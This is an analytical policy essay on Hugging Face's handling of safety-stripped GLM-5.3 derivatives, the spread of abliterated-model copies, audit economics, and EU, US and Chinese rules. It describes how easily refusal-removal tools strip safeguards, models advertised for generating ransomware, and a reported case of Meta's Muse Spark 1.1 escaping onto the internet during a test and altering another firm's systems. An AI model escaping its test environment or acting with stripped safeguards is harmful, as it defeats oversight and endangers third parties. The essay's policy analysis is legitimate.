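Hugging Face's policy matters most because the site is much larger than the others. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the company's terms, dates the policy to 10 April 2025 and had recorded no changes as of 21 October 2026. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend or close accounts. Uploaders can complain to the company or go to an outside body that settles such disputes.

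The policy also requires people to take steps before uploading to minimise the risk that others could use their content to produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' index describes this as a duty of Australian users. Another clause lets Hugging Face act against content outside its listed categories as machine learning develops, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause sets no criteria for doing so. An uploader therefore can't predict from the text alone what the company will remove.

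Anyone can report a model page, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report opens a public discussion. Other users can then contribute evidence and see how the company responds. However, the person reporting the model has to accuse its uploader in public, and the discussion may alert people who want to save a copy.

A written ban doesn't guarantee that a repository will remove the models it prohibits. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the site's policy.

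### The removal of one GLM-5.3 derivative

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose title described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The uploader, Audnai, kept several other pages. One offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted the page's conditions, and Audnai claimed that this model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, asked the company why it had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but not others, and got no answer.

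Another account's GLM-5.3 derivative also stayed online. Its page called it "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware and programs that record what people type. The policy's ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code seems to apply to this model as much as to the removed one. Hugging Face may act only on models people report, or it may know something about the removed model that outsiders don't.

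Audnai's surviving GLM-5.3 page has the same title as the removed one, without the words "for offensive cyber". If both pages held the same weights, the removal changed little except the label.

A rule that punishes uploaders for honest labels could make adverse selection worse. In the running example, the dental firm stayed on the repository because half of the unsafe models were labeled "uncensored". If uploaders drop the labels to avoid removal but leave the models up, an unmarked model is worth 70 again and the firm leaves.

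Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, GitHub looks at a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links, and the kind of support its maintainers provide, as well as its title. This is a better basis for a decision, but it takes a reviewer longer to check, and an uploader can still write a bland description. A repository could add a short behavioural test, so that changing the description wouldn't be enough to keep a model on the site.

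None of this can yet be attributed to Nvidia, which announced in September that it would buy Hugging Face. In December it still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI.

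Nvidia has promised that people will still be able to upload and download the models they choose. The promise appears in a regulatory filing, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026). Taken literally, it would rule out removing any model, so Nvidia presumably means that it won't favour some developers over others. Jensen Huang, who made the promise, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then pledged to keep fighting for open-source AI, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026).

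### Should a repository host safety-stripped models at all?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a tool that automatically removes refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine". On this view, the person who misuses the answer is to blame, and most users have harmless purposes.

Security work provides the best examples of a harmless purpose. In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse the records of an attack on its own systems, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). GLM-5.2 was an ordinary open-weight model with its refusals in place. The incident is therefore a good argument for open weights and for models that refuse fewer legitimate requests, but a weaker one for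 removing refusals altogether.

Some defenders want more than that. Abliteration.ai, a company that sells access to modified models such as GLM-5.3, argues that security teams have to reproduce what attackers do. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* also quotes a critic, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who compares such models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Unlike a repository, a company that sells access can at least watch for abuse and cut off a customer.

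Both sides agree that a determined criminal could remove a model's refusals without a repository's help. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that this is still very different from offering the modified model to everyone without restriction. How much a repository achieves by taking down such a model therefore depends on how hard it is to remove the refusals again.

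Stripping the safeguards from a small model is very easy. According to WYSU, Heretic needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. *Anthropic avverte sulle capacità di hacking di GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks an expert team could strip GLM-5.3 with $1,200 of computing, about a quarter of what Anthropic spent. Removing a stripped 8-billion-parameter model from a repository probably delays people by only an afternoon, but removing a stripped GLM-5.3 could stop a teenager with no budget or training if there is no other copy.

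### Copies and the people who make them

There usually is another copy. In its September 2026 study of uncensored models, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and went through every page of 15 prolific uploaders. This produced 17,727 candidates published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as false matches, which left:

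| Kind of page | Number |
|---|---|
| Original safety-stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgments, so the exact totals are uncertain. Like Sokhansanj's survey, the search missed models listed without the keywords, and it did not cover ModelScope.

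Each original has about 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the copies are unevenly spread. One popular producer, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other people made about 1,800 copies of them, or more than nine each. The remaining originals average just under two copies each.

Removing a producer's page often leaves the most convenient versions online, because many of these copies, which are small enough for a laptop, belong to people with no connection to the producer. Only 24% of producers also redistribute models. Production has sped up too, from about 89 originals a month before Heretic came out in November 2025 to about 338 a month in the following four and a half months.

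Copies outside Hugging Face matter at least as much. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified a quarter of them as openly malicious. Of all these applications, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed a model and Ollama kept it, most of those applications would probably still work.

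Redistribution is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). 10a Labs concludes that action against a few redistributors would reduce availability more than similar action against producers.

Banning the three accounts would have an effect at first, but it might not last. Suppose a model has three copies, each with an independent 52% chance of belonging to one of those accounts. The ban would remove all three copies only 14% of the time. Other people could also replace the removed copies, because compressing a model takes little skill.

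Triangle104's profile and models have disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that copies of the models remain elsewhere but doesn't count them, so its study can't show how much effect the disappearance had. A follow-up count of those copies would be the best available test of a rule aimed at redistributors.

Banning such accounts would also remove many harmless models. RichardErkhov has published more than 26,000 models, so the 364 uncensored copies are about 1.4% of the total. (10a Labs gives 6% without explaining the difference.) People like the student with the laptop depend on these conversions.

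It would make more sense to set duties for accounts that publish over, say, 100 conversions. Their owners would have to identify each model's parent by its hash, repeat any warning on the parent's page, and withdraw the conversion if the repository removes the parent. This should add little work, since the largest accounts already use automated or partly automated systems, and the owners would probably comply to protect their valuable accounts. Someone could avoid the rule by spreading conversions over many small accounts, but would lose the reputation that attracts users.

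Repositories could also share the hashes of removed files, which would let Ollama recognise an exact copy immediately, but a new conversion of the same model would have a different hash. Comparing weights is less useful here than it was for finding a model's parent, because abliteration changes the weights so little that the abliterated model can look almost identical to the original. After finding a close match, the repository would need to send the model perhaps 50 harmful requests to tell whether it was the original or the abliterated version.

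### What compulsory certification does to small projects

A repository might require a certificate for every model to keep out unsafe ones, but this rule can also keep out little-used safe models. Under the earlier assumptions, an audit costs 15 and passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Suppose a hobbyist has a safe model that helps people identify mosses. It has few users, so its adoption is worth only 10 even when everyone knows it is safe. Having it audited would bring an expected loss of 5.5 (0.95 × 10 − 15), so the hobbyist stops publishing.

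The fee drives out any safe uploader who has no closed alternative and whose model would earn less than about 16. On a site where most models have very few downloads, it would probably drive out most of them. If 300 of the 500 safe uploaders were in this position, the rule would remove their models along with the unsafe ones.

A subsidy would keep the hobbyist, but a badly designed one would also bring back the rival. The table shows each uploader's expected gain from applying, compared with what they could earn without the repository. For simplicity, we assume the hobbyist and the rival could earn nothing elsewhere.

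| Who pays for the audit | Hobbyist with a safe model | Dental firm | Careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uploader pays 15 | −5.5 | +9 | −5 |
| The repository pays 10 and the uploader pays 5 | +4 | +13 | +4 |
| The uploader leaves a deposit of 15 and gets it back on passing | +9 | +23 | −3.5 |

With the partial subsidy, a 10% chance of passing is worth more to the rival than his share of the fee, so he applies. A refundable deposit still keeps him away, but the repository then has to pay for the audits, and a hobbyist must be able to do without the deposit until it is refunded. The repository still couldn't afford full audits for every model, so it has to require less of most of them.

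One way to set tiers is by how many people use a model. The repository should add up the downloads of a model and its copies, because otherwise an uploader can stay below a threshold of 10,000 by splitting 40,000 downloads among five pages. It also has to act quickly, since a page like the fake Privacy Filter can become popular within a day. Download counts are easy to inflate, so a malicious competitor could push a hobbyist's model over the threshold to make its owner pay for a costly audit. That is a good reason for the repository to pay for any checks that a rise in downloads triggers.

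Tiers based on capability work better for serious misuse, because a dangerous model can do a lot of harm even if only a few people use it. A derivative should normally start in its parent's tier. The dental model would then stay near the bottom, while a hobbyist's version of GLM-5.3 would be near the top, even though the hobbyist can't afford a full audit. The repository could let the parent's tampering certificate cover any derivative made within the certificate's stated budget, and require only an automated test of the new version.

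| Tier | Models | Requirement | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | All | File scan, declared parent and a statement of whether anyone has tested the model | Repository |
| Wide reach | Models whose combined copies pass a download threshold | Automated refusal test with published results | Repository |
| High capability | The most capable models | Full audit, including tests after tampering | Original developer |
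| Derivatives of high-capability models | Versions made within the tampering budget | Automated test of the new version | Repository |

The basic tier costs the hobbyist a few minutes.

### What European and American law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on providers, the people or companies that put a model or system on the market. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

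Open release removes the first two of these duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights and basic information about it are public. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that excludes commercial use doesn't qualify, and neither does a model that people have to pay for. Uploading a model to an open repository doesn't in itself count as charging for it.

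The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk" under the Act. The law presumes this once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack, whether or not the weights are open. The Act does not require an outside auditor to certify a general-purpose model. A separate exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't cover high-risk uses, prohibited practices or the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, so the clinic's patients must still be told that the assistant isn't human.

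The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Özcan and colleagues, because developers can't easily monitor open weights after release, the code encourages them to add safeguards beforehand, document the model clearly and warn the people who build on it.

People who modify a model can become providers themselves. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ calculations. Fine-tuning that model on the dental firm's 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷, less than a millionth as many, so the firm doesn't become a provider.

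Someone who strips a model's refusals would escape too. Anthropic spent 2,200 GPU-hours on GLM-5.3, which comes to at most about 8 × 10²¹ calculations if each chip runs at 10¹⁵ a second, roughly the top speed of a modern chip. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only above 10²³ calculations, and a third of that is 3.3 × 10²². Removing GLM-5.3's refusals therefore falls below the line, however much computing went into the original model. A threshold based on computing covers a company that retrains a model extensively but misses the change that affects safety most, because that change takes little computing. Other laws may still apply to someone who distributes the result for a criminal purpose.

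The AI Act contains few rules for hosts, which mostly come under the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that law, a host has no general duty to monitor uploads and isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it must act promptly once it knows. It must also let people report such material and give uploaders its reasons for a removal, so Audnai may have received an explanation that the public never saw. However, a safety-stripped model isn't obviously illegal, so a host may not have to act when told that a model no longer refuses requests.

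President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's order on advanced AI in January 2025. His administration has since set up a voluntary safety review for AI models and has published little about it. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that the review "apparently" excludes open-weight models. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models.

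MacCarthy thinks the exclusion makes no sense. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and he sees no reason why that should exempt it from the same tests. One objection is that anyone can strip an open model's safeguards. He replies that people can also remove them from closed models by fine-tuning. The comparison isn't very good, because the company that runs a closed model can monitor fine-tuning and refuse it. A better reply is that a test, like a certificate, still helps everyone who runs the model unaltered.

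China may restrict open weights sooner than either. In October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent then reduced its new model's hacking abilities before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen. An export law, like fear of misuse, gives developers a reason to leave the repository that a safety certificate can't remove.

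### Releasing the most capable models in stages

In a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as its tested risks allow. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but was still valuable to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank and other medical databases screen their users. Other people could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that runs it without handing over the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

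Public AI safety institutes would help to set the thresholds, with advice from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. According to the report, these institutes have different priorities, no common standard exists, and developers would have to pay for screening, monitoring and computers. Nothing would change for the dental firm, which is the proposal's main advantage over compulsory certificates for everyone.

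The restricted download is the weakest part of staged release. If 1,000 researchers have the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. A sandbox avoids this risk, but researchers who need to examine or change the weights may find it too limiting. Staged release also does little good if another developer publishes an equally capable model without any conditions.

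Mint reports that in July 2026, 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed a letter asking the US government not to place undue limits on open-weight models. The companies argued that these models widen access, increase competition and give businesses more control over the technology. Several of the signatories profit from open models, and the Centre for Future Generations found few studies that measure the economic benefits directly. But a small firm clearly benefits, because it can build a dental assistant without asking permission or paying for each answer.

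Opponents also argue that a ban would mainly stop law-abiding users, because copies of the weights spread within minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from a few large sites and cloud companies, which American law can reach. He is probably right that a ban would stop ordinary businesses from using a model, but governments seldom worry about those businesses. Criminals could still use foreign sites, so he wants the United States and China to cooperate on the most dangerous models.

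Anyone can remove a small model's refusals in minutes, so strict rules for small models would achieve very little and might do some damage. A student who can't find a model on Hugging Face may instead download a file that nobody has scanned from a link in a chat group.
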